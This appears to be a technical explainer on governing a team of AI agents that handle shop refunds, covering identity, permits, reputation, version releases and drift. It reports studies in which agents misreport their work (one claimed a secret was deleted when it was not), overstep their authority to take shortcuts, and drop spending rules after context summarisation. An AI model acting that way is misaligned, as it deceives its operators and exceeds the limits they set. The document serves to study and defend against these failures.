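Shapira and colleagues point out that an LLM receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it can't reliably tell who is giving an order. The harness can do this instead. It has the ID of the account or agent that sent each message, and a program can compare that ID with the owner's before the model reads anything.

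The agents also reported work they hadn't done. One agent, which had no tool for deleting a confidential email, reset its own email program and said the secret was gone. But its owner could still see the email in the online mailbox, and the agent had lost access to its email.

Agents can correctly refuse a request even when their way of checking it is poor. Two agents got an email saying that someone had stolen their owner's accounts. They rightly suspected a trick, but they checked by asking the owner's chat account, which the email said was among those stolen. Each then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation.

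Shapira and colleagues looked for individual examples of failure and didn't estimate how often agents fail, so their study shows that these failures can happen with capable models, but not that they are common. They used an early version of the agent software, and the agents resisted many attacks, including more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands.

### Signed descriptions of outside agents

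Within the refund team, the shop's own program starts every agent and can label every message with its sender. It has no such control over a customer's AI assistant or a courier company's agent. In April 2025, Google announced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) as a way for agents like these to work together (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). Each agent publishes an agent card, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a file listing the agent's identity, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in to it.

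The publisher can sign the card. The publisher's software puts the card into a standard form, so that differences in spacing don't matter, and signs the result. The shop's software puts its copy into the same form and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed the card's content, the check fails. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that without this protection, someone who alters a card on its way to the shop could redirect the shop's messages to another computer or remove a login requirement. Signing and checking are both optional in A2A.

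A valid signature doesn't make the card true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from June 2026, describes agent cards as self-claims and finds nothing in a card that shows who vouches for it. A thief can write a card for an invented courier and sign it with their own key. The shop therefore needs a list of signers it accepts, which is why *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* refers to a "recognized signer". The Agentic AI Foundation notes that standard A2A software already includes the signing functions, so most of the work is keeping that list up to date and replacing lost or stolen keys.

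### Permission for one payment

The shop can limit what a known sender may do by issuing permits (access tokens). A permit for claim 4107 might allow one refund of up to £40 to the original card within the next ten minutes. The shop delegates a small part of its authority to the payer, and the payment system rejects any request the permit doesn't cover.

Many companies don't work this way yet. *Back to the Future*, a post by staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people sharing their passwords with agents, which makes it hard to tell from the records whether the person or the agent acted. Other agents use keys that never expire and that work for anyone who finds them. The post recommends that every agent have its own credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it, and short-lived permits with a narrow scope. A permit can also require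 proof that its user holds a particular secret key, so a thief who copies only the permit can't use it.

A2A 1.0 requires a permission check on every operation. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the check must come before any lookup that could reveal whether a task exists. The shop still has to decide what each caller may do.

A permit can't show that the customer is owed the money. If a misleading email tricks the payer, the payer still holds a valid permit, but its narrow scope limits the loss to £40. A permit for "refunds" in general would allow a far larger loss. Narrow permits take time to design, need a service to issue them, and sometimes block legitimate work.

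Asking a person to approve every step isn't a good substitute. NIST warns that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. A manager who had to approve all 1,000 daily claims would soon do the same.

### Official work on agent identity

NIST has not yet published final guidance on agent identity, but in February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) issued a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In it, the NCCoE asks how an agent can prove it is authorised to take a specific action, how to link its actions to a person who authorised them, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. The NCCoE proposes to build on existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a program act for a user without the user's password.

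The project will begin with agents inside organisations, where the owner can control and observe them. Booth and colleagues may study agents from untrusted outside sources later, so the first results won't cover how the shop should deal with customers' assistants.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference session on 10 November. A demonstration project was then still being planned. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), was still inviting comments that month. The page offers a summary of the responses and a collection of resources. The NCCoE eventually aims to produce a practice guide with tested examples.

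Companies that answered a separate NIST request agree on much of this. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare among those calling for measures such as unique credentials for agents, limited permissions and a way to withdraw them at machine speed. They regard NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

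### Reputation from past work

A known agent with a valid permit may still do poor work, and its record is one way to judge whether it will. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes reputation, an agent's public history, from trust, the threshold that each client sets for a particular task. An agent can improve its reputation by accepting only easy jobs.

Public reputations are also easy to fake. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities, client reviews and independent checks on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected all the identity records and reviews on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

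| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid review once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The standard forbids owners to review their own agents, but one person can open many accounts. The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. The scores also weren't comparable, because reviewers could rate anything from uptime to success rate on any scale. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed live version of the registry for independent checks.

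Reputation deters fraud only if losing it costs more than the fraud brings in. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models this choice, including the cost of starting again under a new identity. Suppose a repair company's agent has a reputation worth £600 in future profit, and a new identity costs £5. The company would lose money by stealing £40 but profit by stealing £4,000. If it had to leave a £5,000 deposit with the shop, the larger theft would no longer be profitable.

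Requiring deposits and long records also makes it harder for new agents to get work. Some harm never gets recorded. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* observes that a leak of private data can be hard to trace to the agent that caused it. The shop's own logs are a better guide than public reviews, since strangers can't add to them and the shop can keep a separate score for each kind of action.

### Evidence and independent checks

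*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six bases for trust between agents, including an agent's own claims, proof, money at stake, reputation and limits on what the agent can do. The main protocols address only part of the problem of trust. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) sorts five of them by purpose. For example, the Model Context Protocol determines which tools an agent can use, A2A helps find the right agent for a task, and ERC-8004 is meant to show which agents deserve trust. Even a trustworthy agent can send a false message, so the team has to check each important claim.

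A sender can make this easier by attaching evidence. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) suggests linking a claim about a payment to its transaction record, and a claim about a service to a signed delivery receipt. If the payer reports "refund sent" with the bank's reference number, a program can look up the payment. But a genuine receipt may belong to another order or an earlier refund, so the program also has to check that the order number, amount and date match the claim. A courier's receipt proves that the parcel arrived, but not that its contents were undamaged. Matching records takes little work once they exist, but somebody has to produce them.

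An independent check gets the facts through a channel the sender doesn't control, as when the refund team's reviewer opens the payment record. The check fails if it relies on the same source as the claim, as when the two agents tried to verify the supposedly stolen account by asking for confirmation from that same account. Independent checks use the most resources, because each one takes another model call or a person's time.

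### Do agents trust each other too much or too little?

A questionnaire is a weak way to measure an agent's trust. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) notes that social scientists disagree on whether different measures of trust match even in people. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) instead counted how often an agent paid to check a teammate's work.

Four agents had to escape from a room with a four-part password, and each knew only its own part. An agent could check another part by paying a coin to work it out for itself. An agent that submitted a wrong password died in the game, and if nobody submitted a password in a round, a random agent died. Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it gave a wrong answer. Chen compared agents that remembered earlier games with copies that didn't. The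 table shows how many checks they made per game, counting checks on the whole team.

| Model | No memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

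Four models cut their checks by about 60 to 85 percent when the teammate was always right. Chen concludes that one early failure keeps checking well above that level, but it hardly changed Sonnet's total number of checks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their checks at the teammate that had failed, while the two Claude models spread theirs across the team.

Failures close together damaged trust more than the same number spread out. After two failures in a row, Sonnet directed 57 percent of its checks at the scripted teammate, compared with 24 percent when the failures were four games apart. If the refund team's agents remembered failures this way, a short database outage could make the reviewer distrust the record reader long after the outage ended. A program that counts each agent's errors would give a steadier record.

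Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most in the harder games and survived only 44 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for GPT-5.1. Almost all its deaths came in rounds where nobody submitted a password. But delay is fatal in the game, whereas a refund can usually wait a day. Chen also used simple arithmetic puzzles and only five to ten runs per condition, so the differences between models are tentative.

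*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested newer models on 324 invented scenarios in which the agent decides three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. The instructions state all the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the lowest-cost choice. GPT-5.6 Sol made that choice at all three stages in 96.9 percent of scenarios. The other six models did so in 56.5 to 81.5 percent.

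Most of the models tested too often. In 32 scenarios, starting without a test cost the least, but Claude Sonnet 5 tested first in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, six of the seven models chose a test that cost 0.30 and would reduce the expected loss by only 0.046. Some models also skipped worthwhile tests, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 scenarios.

The models seem better at recognising a reliable partner than at acting on that knowledge. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) gave models a history of four peers' answers and asked which peer was the most reliable. On hard science questions, frontier models chose correctly more than 85 percent of the time and two small Qwen models did so 40 to 52.5 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. But Chu and Huang gave models the exact probabilities about their partners on some scenarios, with mixed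 results. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones.

Agents can be both too trusting and too suspicious. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* too readily believed people's claims about who they were and what they were entitled to, while many of Chu and Huang's models paid for unnecessary checks on a partner's work. The shop should have a program verify identity and permission every time. The shop, not the agents, should also set the rules for expensive checks.

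### Sending £40 and sending £4,000

Suppose one customer wants £40 back for a cracked toaster, and a hotel wants £4,000 back because all 100 of its toasters arrived cracked. The reviewer can approve the £40 refund, but under rule 8 the £4,000 refund goes to the refunds manager, who must approve it before the payer gets a permit.

| What the payer needs | £40 | £4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of who approved it | The harness confirms that the approval came from the reviewer | The manager approves it while logged in to the shop's own system; an email in the manager's name doesn't count |
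| Permission | A permit for this claim, up to £40, to the original card, for ten minutes | A single-use permit for the exact order, amount and account that the manager approved |
| Confirmation of the facts | A program compares the order, price and account with the payment record and looks for earlier refunds | The same checks, and a member of staff examines photos and the courier's record and phones the hotel |
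| Proof of payment | The entry in the payment log | The bank's own record, which the manager checks |

Staff should call the number the hotel gave when it placed the order, because a thief could have put a different number in the claim. They should also check whether anyone has recently changed the hotel's account details, because comparing details with the database wouldn't reveal a change.

The program's checks cost almost nothing, so every payment should get them. The extra staff check is worth its cost only if

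chance the payment is wrong × share of errors the check catches × loss > cost of the check

Suppose 0.5 percent of approved payments are still wrong, and a staff check costs £4 and catches 80 percent of the errors. A check would prevent an average loss of 16p on a £40 payment and £16 on a £4,000 payment, so it would start to pay for itself at £1,000. If fraud makes 2 percent of large claims wrong, the threshold falls to £250.

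Rule 8 sets the limit at £100. On cost alone, that would make sense only if about 5 percent of the payments just above it were wrong. A low limit is still sensible while the shop doesn't know the true rate. Staff can estimate the rate for small payments by checking five at random each day, at a cost of £20. The manager's decisions will show how often larger claims are wrong.

A thief could get around a limit on each payment by splitting a £4,000 fraud into 100 claims of £40. So before issuing a permit, the program should add up recent refunds to the same customer, card and address, and send the claim to the manager if the total exceeds £100.

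## Registering, releasing and updating agents

The refunds manager may raise the payer's £100 limit once the payer's record justifies it. But if the shop gives the payer a new model in March, its clean record from February becomes much weaker evidence for raising the limit.

Lifecycle management means controlling an agent from registration and testing, through updates and monitoring, to retirement. In *What is agent lifecycle management?*, McGrath and Downie (2026) write that model management covers only the model, while lifecycle management also covers the agent's prompts, tools, memory and permissions. IBM, which published the page, sells lifecycle management software.

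### What counts as a new version

A version of an agent is one exact combination of model, prompt, tools, permissions, memory and harness. Changing any of these makes a new version, because it can change what the agent does. For example, if the order database starts returning dates as 03/04 instead of 3 April, the record reader may swap the day and the month, even though its model and prompt haven't changed.

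The harness is easy to overlook, and studies disagree about how much it matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68 percent of a set of software bugs when run in one harness and 34 percent in another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer service tasks by four tasks, though chance could account for about two of them.

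A larger study, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), found smaller effects. It ran seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. Switching harnesses typically changed the result on 13 percent of 45 hard bugs, and so did rerunning the same harness. Averaged over the seven models, no harness did better than another. Some of the earlier gaps may come from poor connections between harness and benchmark. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a full one.

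The harness still mattered for particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had reached the length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points above one of them. The shop therefore can't assume that a harness will work well with the next model because it worked well with the last. Popular harnesses also have more than two releases a day, so the shop has to pin the harness version as well as the model version.

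Memory is a problem because an agent that keeps notes changes itself between claims. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends preventing an agent from changing itself during a trial, because a changed agent is no longer the one that passed the tests. The shop can freeze an agent's notes during a trial and treat any later set of notes as a new version. The payer avoids the problem by starting every claim with an empty memory.

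### A register entry for the payer

The shop needs a register to know which version of each agent is running and who is responsible for it. *AgentHub* (2025), a design for a shared register of agents, requires a fixed identifier, capabilities, permissions, dependencies and a lifecycle state such as "active" or "retired". The shop should add an owner, a purpose, a review date and a condition for retirement. The payer's entry could look like this:

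| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and state | Payer 3.2, active since 2 November 2026 |
| Owner | The refunds manager |
| Purpose | Prepares each refund and sends it after approval |
| Model | Claude Sonnet 4.6, from Anthropic's own service |
| Prompt, harness, tools | Prompt 14, harness 2.8, payment tool 5 |
| Memory | None between claims |
| Permissions | One refund per permit, only to the account that paid; over £100 only with the manager's approval |
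| Depends on | The policy checker's messages (format 4), the reviewer's approval, the permit service, the payment system |
| Agents that depend on it | The reviewer, which reads the prepared payment |
| Test evidence | Results for version 3.2 only |
| Review date | 19 December 2026 |
| Retirement condition | A program takes over the payments, or the model retires |

The review date depends on when the model could retire. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 17 February 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice. If the model is retiring that day, the manager will know by 19 December 2026.

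AgentHub ties each test result to one version and records every change of state, with the date and reason, in an append-only log. If a customer disputes a refund from October, staff can see that version 3.1 issued it and look up the evidence for that version.

A register is of little use if people fill it in weeks after a release. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) makes registration the first step. Each agent is registered as a draft, and a program checks its test scores before the agent can be submitted for approval. Other software can find only published agents, and a program demotes an agent if its scores later fall too low. The shop could get much the same effect if its coordinator started only versions that the register lists as active.

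### Releasing a new policy checker

Suppose the shop wants to move the policy checker to a newer model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* divides a release into four states. The new version starts as a frozen candidate, passes its tests, handles a limited amount of live work (a "canary" trial), and then becomes the permanent version.

The shop should change one thing at a time. *AI Assurance* (2026) rates changing the model and the prompt together as the riskiest kind of update, because a tester can't tell which one caused a fault. The shop therefore runs the new model with the old prompt first. If the model needs a different prompt, the shop tests that as a separate change.

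Both versions now decide the same 300 old claims, five times each. The shop sets the thresholds before seeing any results. It might require that no run breaks a hard rule, that pass^5 is no lower than before and that the cost rises by no more than 10 percent. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including previous failures in the fixed test set and rerunning it after every change to the model, the prompts or the main documents. A new edition of the refund policy is such a change for the policy checker.

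An agent's average score can stay the same while its results improve on some claims and get worse on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a different harness can change which tasks an agent solves without improving its overall score. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates on six benchmarks and found that an update can raise average accuracy and still cause failures on cases the old model got right. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted these failures, so the shop has to compare the old and new results claim by claim.

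*RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests where the old and new versions choose different types of outcome, such as granting a refund, refusing it or passing the claim to a person. If they differ on 18 of the 300 claims, the measure is 6 percent, and staff read those 18. If two runs of the old version already differ on 12 claims, most of the 18 may be ordinary variation. The measure misses a refund that falls from £38 to £35, because both versions granted one, so the shop also has to compare the amounts.

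Old claims may not resemble next week's, so a shadow trial has the new version decide live claims alongside the old one, while only the old version's decisions take effect. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested this step on embodied agents, which control machines such as robots. In each repetition, the shadow trial exposed 8 cases of unstable retrying and 17 breaches or shifts of policy that isolated tests had missed. Refund agents also face late replies and unfamiliar inputs that a frozen test set lacks. A shadow trial can't show how customers would answer the new version's questions, because customers never receive those questions.

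The new version then takes 5 percent of the live claims, or 50 a day. The shop decides beforehand what will stop the trial, such as a single attempt to pay a wrong account, and who may stop it. It also records both versions, the start and end times, the number of claims and any alerts. The shop may be unable to recover a mistaken payment, so a member of staff should approve each refund the new version grants. At £4 a check, that costs at most £200 a day.

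If the trial goes well, the share rises to half and then to all claims, and the shop keeps the old version ready in case it has to go back. Going back can also do harm. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge how well search results match a query, and found that returning to the old model after a successful upgrade could break substantially more cases than the upgrade had broken. If the new policy checker corrects 30 of the old one's mistakes and makes 10 new ones, going back fixes the 10 but brings back the 30. The shop should go back at once if the new version breaks a hard rule, but for a few ordinary mistakes it may do better to repair the new version, though neither choice recovers money already paid out.

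### How many claims it takes to see a difference

Suppose the old version gets 97 percent of claims right and the new one gets 96 percent, which means ten more wrong claims a day. The shop wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, known as 80 percent power, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of claims each version has to handle is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.04) / 0.01² ≈ 5,300

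If the shop splits its live work evenly, each version handles 500 claims a day and the test takes 11 days. In that time, the new version gets about 53 more claims wrong than the old one would have.

A 5 percent trial is far slower. Because the old version handles so many claims, the new one needs only about 3,100, but at 50 a day, collecting them takes nine weeks. The small trial catches large faults much sooner. If the new version were right only 90 percent of the time, about 150 claims would be enough, which would take three days.

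A shadow trial can detect small differences faster, because both versions decide the same claims. Suppose the old version alone is right on 2 percent of claims and the new version alone on 1 percent. The difference is again one percentage point, but the shop needs only about 2,350 claims, or less than three days' work. At 19p a run, the extra runs cost about £450. Staff need to check only the 70 or so claims on which the versions differ, because matching decisions are either both right or both wrong and don't affect the comparison. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on nearly 7 percent of claims and the shop would again need 5,300 claims.

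A test can miss a real difference between two versions. If both versions get 97 percent of 300 claims right in a single run, the new version could still plausibly be almost 3 points worse, which would mean 27 more wrong claims a day. Published comparisons often have the same weakness. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 coding tasks detects a gap of a dozen points only about half the time, and that one with 445 tasks detects a gap of about 5 points four times in five. A better rule for promotion would therefore limit how much worse the new version could plausibly be.

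### When the provider changes the model

A provider can replace a model, alter its settings or withdraw it, but everything above assumes that the shop decides when to change. The best-known early study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of two models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent, while GPT-3.5's improved.

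The GPT-4 versions compared in the same study were openly identified as different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. The drop in coding results therefore does not support the claim in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) that a model can get worse without a change of version. It shows how much two successive versions can differ, and why customers should know which one they are using.

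Many customers don't know which version of a model they are using, because their software requests it by an alias, a general name that the provider can point at a newer version. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Google Cloud likewise moves its automatic aliases to the latest stable model. FINOS's *Non-deterministic and non-reproducible outputs*, part of a list of controls for the finance industry, recommends pinning, which means requesting one exact version and recording it.

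Even then, the customer has to trust the provider about which model is running. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers, and none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in its published safety tests. Fewer than half documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions. One researcher did the scoring, though a co-author checked the evidence. Behaviour can also depend on the host, because Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service adds content filters that OpenAI's own doesn't have.

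Chauvin and colleagues tested 189 model services from ten providers for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months in 2025, they sent each service the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly with server load, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable because their files are published. None were in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. No provider confirmed a change, although one replied that it makes changes regularly.

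Their check costs about 14 cents a year per service, compared with $332 for hourly runs of a small benchmark. It works only on services that return these probabilities, as 23 percent of those on one large marketplace did. The shop can use the check to decide when to rerun its 300 claims, but not to find out whether a change affects refunds.

Retirement is the most predictable change, and the notice varies widely.

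| Provider | Notice before a model retires | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for general models and 3 for specialised ones; sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, after 6 months' notice |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5 retired on 30 November 2026, after 61 days' notice |
| Google Cloud (policy in May 2026) | Sets a date once the next stable version is out; blocks new access a month before | Gemini 2.0 Flash was due to retire on 1 June 2026 |

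OpenAI allows itself a shorter period if safety or compliance requires it, and its list gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months. Companies that sell access to another provider's models may set their own dates. According to Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o services to start on 9 March 2026, three weeks before the model's retirement there. A customer who planned to switch on the retirement date could already have been running a different model for weeks.

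Sixty days is enough for a shadow trial and an 11-day split, but not for nine weeks at 5 percent. It also limits how long the old version can serve as a fallback, because requests to a retired model fail. Some customers can lose a fallback even earlier. In September 2026, Google limited Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already been using them, although it hadn't announced their retirement. The shop should therefore occasionally send its fallback version a few test claims.

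Providers also change settings and shut down services. Anthropic extended its ban on temperature settings to every model in the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026. OpenAI scheduled its prompt storage and its service for running tests to shut down on 30 November 2026. A shop that keeps its own copies of its prompts and test claims can move them to another service.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, until the agent has passed its tests again. That makes sense for a high-risk agent that uses an alias, because its model may already have changed. If the shop has pinned the version, it can keep paying refunds with the current version while it tests the new one.

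### Why replacing one agent can upset the others

Agents that work together for months come to depend on how the others behave, because people adjust each agent's prompt until the team works. Suppose the old policy checker wrote a long explanation whenever a claim was borderline, so staff told the reviewer agent to check claims with long explanations most closely. Its replacement decides more claims correctly but writes three lines about every one. The reviewer then checks none of them closely, and the team may pay more wrong refunds than before, even though both agents do well in their own tests.

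AWS's *Predictable task execution* warns that teams break in this way when the agent on one side of a hand-over changes independently of the other. The warning draws on the experience of Amazon's engineers, and no experiment has measured how often this happens in teams like this one. Studies of single agents do show that a model can become closely fitted to its harness. Liu and Han cite a finding that models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when they moved to another, while models without that training varied far less.

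Detailed prompts can have the same effect. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, for nearly every model family, a prompt that led the model through many fixed steps caused more regressions after an update than a simpler prompt did. The paper suggests that a small shift in one step can change the final judgement. A policy checker with a 12-step prompt may therefore need more retesting than one with a short prompt.

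Format changes cause more obvious trouble. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a common symptom of a model update is output that other software can no longer read. The harness's format check will catch this, but it won't catch the shorter explanations.

The shop therefore has to test a new agent inside the whole team, with the other agents unchanged, and judge it by the final payments. The "depends on" fields in the register show which agents a change could affect. When a model is retired, all four agents may need to switch models at the same time, and then nobody can tell which replacement caused a fault. Replacing them one at a time would take 44 of the 60 days with an 11-day split for each, or 12 days with a three-day shadow trial for each.

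### What official frameworks require

Of the main official frameworks, only the EU's AI Act is binding. NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework for AI in general. As Pan and colleagues summarise it, an organisation should assign responsibility, control changes, map the setting the system works in, test and monitor the system, and correct what goes wrong. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work on agents isn't binding either, but often influences what supervisors and buyers expect. A supplier may therefore have to follow it to win a contract.

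Singapore published a framework specifically for agents in January 2026. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists its four steps: assess risks and limit what agents can do, keep people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train users. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, following the framework is voluntary, but an organisation remains legally accountable for what its agents do. The framework applies to agents that a company buys as well as those it builds.

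The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide on credit. Providers must collect and analyse data on how these systems perform for as long as they are in use. Companies that use them must monitor them and keep their logs for at least six months. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the leasing federation Leaseurope, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

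A refund team is probably not high-risk under the Act, though a similar team that decided on loans would be. The loan team's owner would also have to work out when an update counts as a "substantial modification", which can trigger new obligations. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the European Commission's guidance for general-purpose models sets a threshold based on computing power, which mainly suits further training of a model. The threshold is little help in judging a new prompt, tool or safety filter, although any of these can change an agent's decisions.

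## Detecting drift in agents that are running

Release tests show how the refund team behaves before it takes on live work. The team may then run for months, and its behaviour can change even if its model, prompts and tools stay the same. Drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour away from an earlier baseline or its specification.

Suppose the team normally escalates 4 percent of its 1,000 daily claims to the refunds manager, and one month the rate rises to 5 percent. The increase may be due to drift or chance, since an unchanged team can escalate 35 claims one day and 46 the next.

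The mix of claims may also have changed. Suppose 90 percent of claims concern the shop's own stock, and the team escalates 2 percent of those. The other 10 percent concern goods from outside suppliers, whose delivery records are often missing, and the team escalates 22 percent of those. The overall escalation rate is then 4 percent. If the suppliers' share grows to 15 percent during a sale, the overall rate rises to 5 percent even though every agent behaves exactly as before. The provider may also have changed the model, in which case the shop has a new version to test.

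Researchers sometimes use the word "drift" for a fault that doesn't change over time. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a tempting shortcut beyond the agent's authority, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve an email. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 57 percent of runs, although for 86 percent of the tasks they analysed, at least one run by some model succeeded without overstepping. The rates hardly varied between repeated runs, and most of the overstepping came early, when agents collected more data than they needed. Testing before release can find a stable fault like this, but monitoring for changes over time will not.

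### How an agent changes while its model stays the same

An LLM's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while an agent works, but each reply depends on the whole context, which changes. If every claim starts with an empty context and no stored notes, almost nothing can build up. But suppose the shop keeps the reviewer in one conversation all day, so that it needn't reread the policy for each claim, and lets it write notes for the next day.

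As a conversation grows, an agent may stop following some of its rules. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models debug a simulated web application under eight formatting rules, which they read once near the start. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73 percent of runs at the fifth turn, 33 percent at the 16th and 20 percent at the 25th, but it included a required incident number every time.

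Gamage's results only partly support the conclusion that models stop following prohibitions over time but keep following requirements. Mistral obeyed its bans on the first person and on the word "however" in at least 90 percent of runs. Qwen 3.5 often left out one of the required phrases, and Gemma 4 31B kept nearly every rule throughout. Still, an agent can keep writing a required log entry long after it has begun to break a ban, so the entry doesn't show that the agent is following its other rules.

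In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow standing rules after a harness summarises a long conversation, as Codex does. Each agent received a rule, such as a $100 limit on purchases, did a long stretch of routine work, and then got a request that would break the rule. With the full history in context, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one summary, they broke it in 30 percent of runs. In a separate test with four rounds of summarising, they broke it in 78 percent.

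Losing the rule seems to matter more than the length of the conversation. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule with 5,900 tokens of uncut history, but it did in 60 percent of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back. The summaries were very short, which made the losses worse. The violation rate was 7 percent with a 300-word limit and 28 percent with a 15-word limit. Agents mostly kept to safety norms they had already learned in training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, but a £100 limit that exists only in the shop's instructions is much easier to lose.

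Stored notes can carry drift from one conversation into the next. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, put preferences such as impatience or thrift into the memories of eight models, then gave them tasks where those preferences didn't apply. The agents' tool inputs got worse at a rate of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. A note that "the manager dislikes delays" might likewise lead the reviewer to open fewer records. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that repeated summarising can make stored facts less accurate, and that an agent may save a clumsy workaround as its standard method.

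An agent also tends to imitate its own earlier output, including its mistakes, because a model continues a text in a likely way and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers from a list, and edited the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at the 100th turn. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

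Habits can pass between agents in the same way, because one agent's output enters another's context. An agent may also put its own role above the team's task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a verifier that rejects results that already meet the goal. If the refund team's reviewer did this, it would reject more good claims twice, and rule 8 would send those claims to the manager, which alone could raise the escalation rate to 5 percent.

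### Experiments on goal drift

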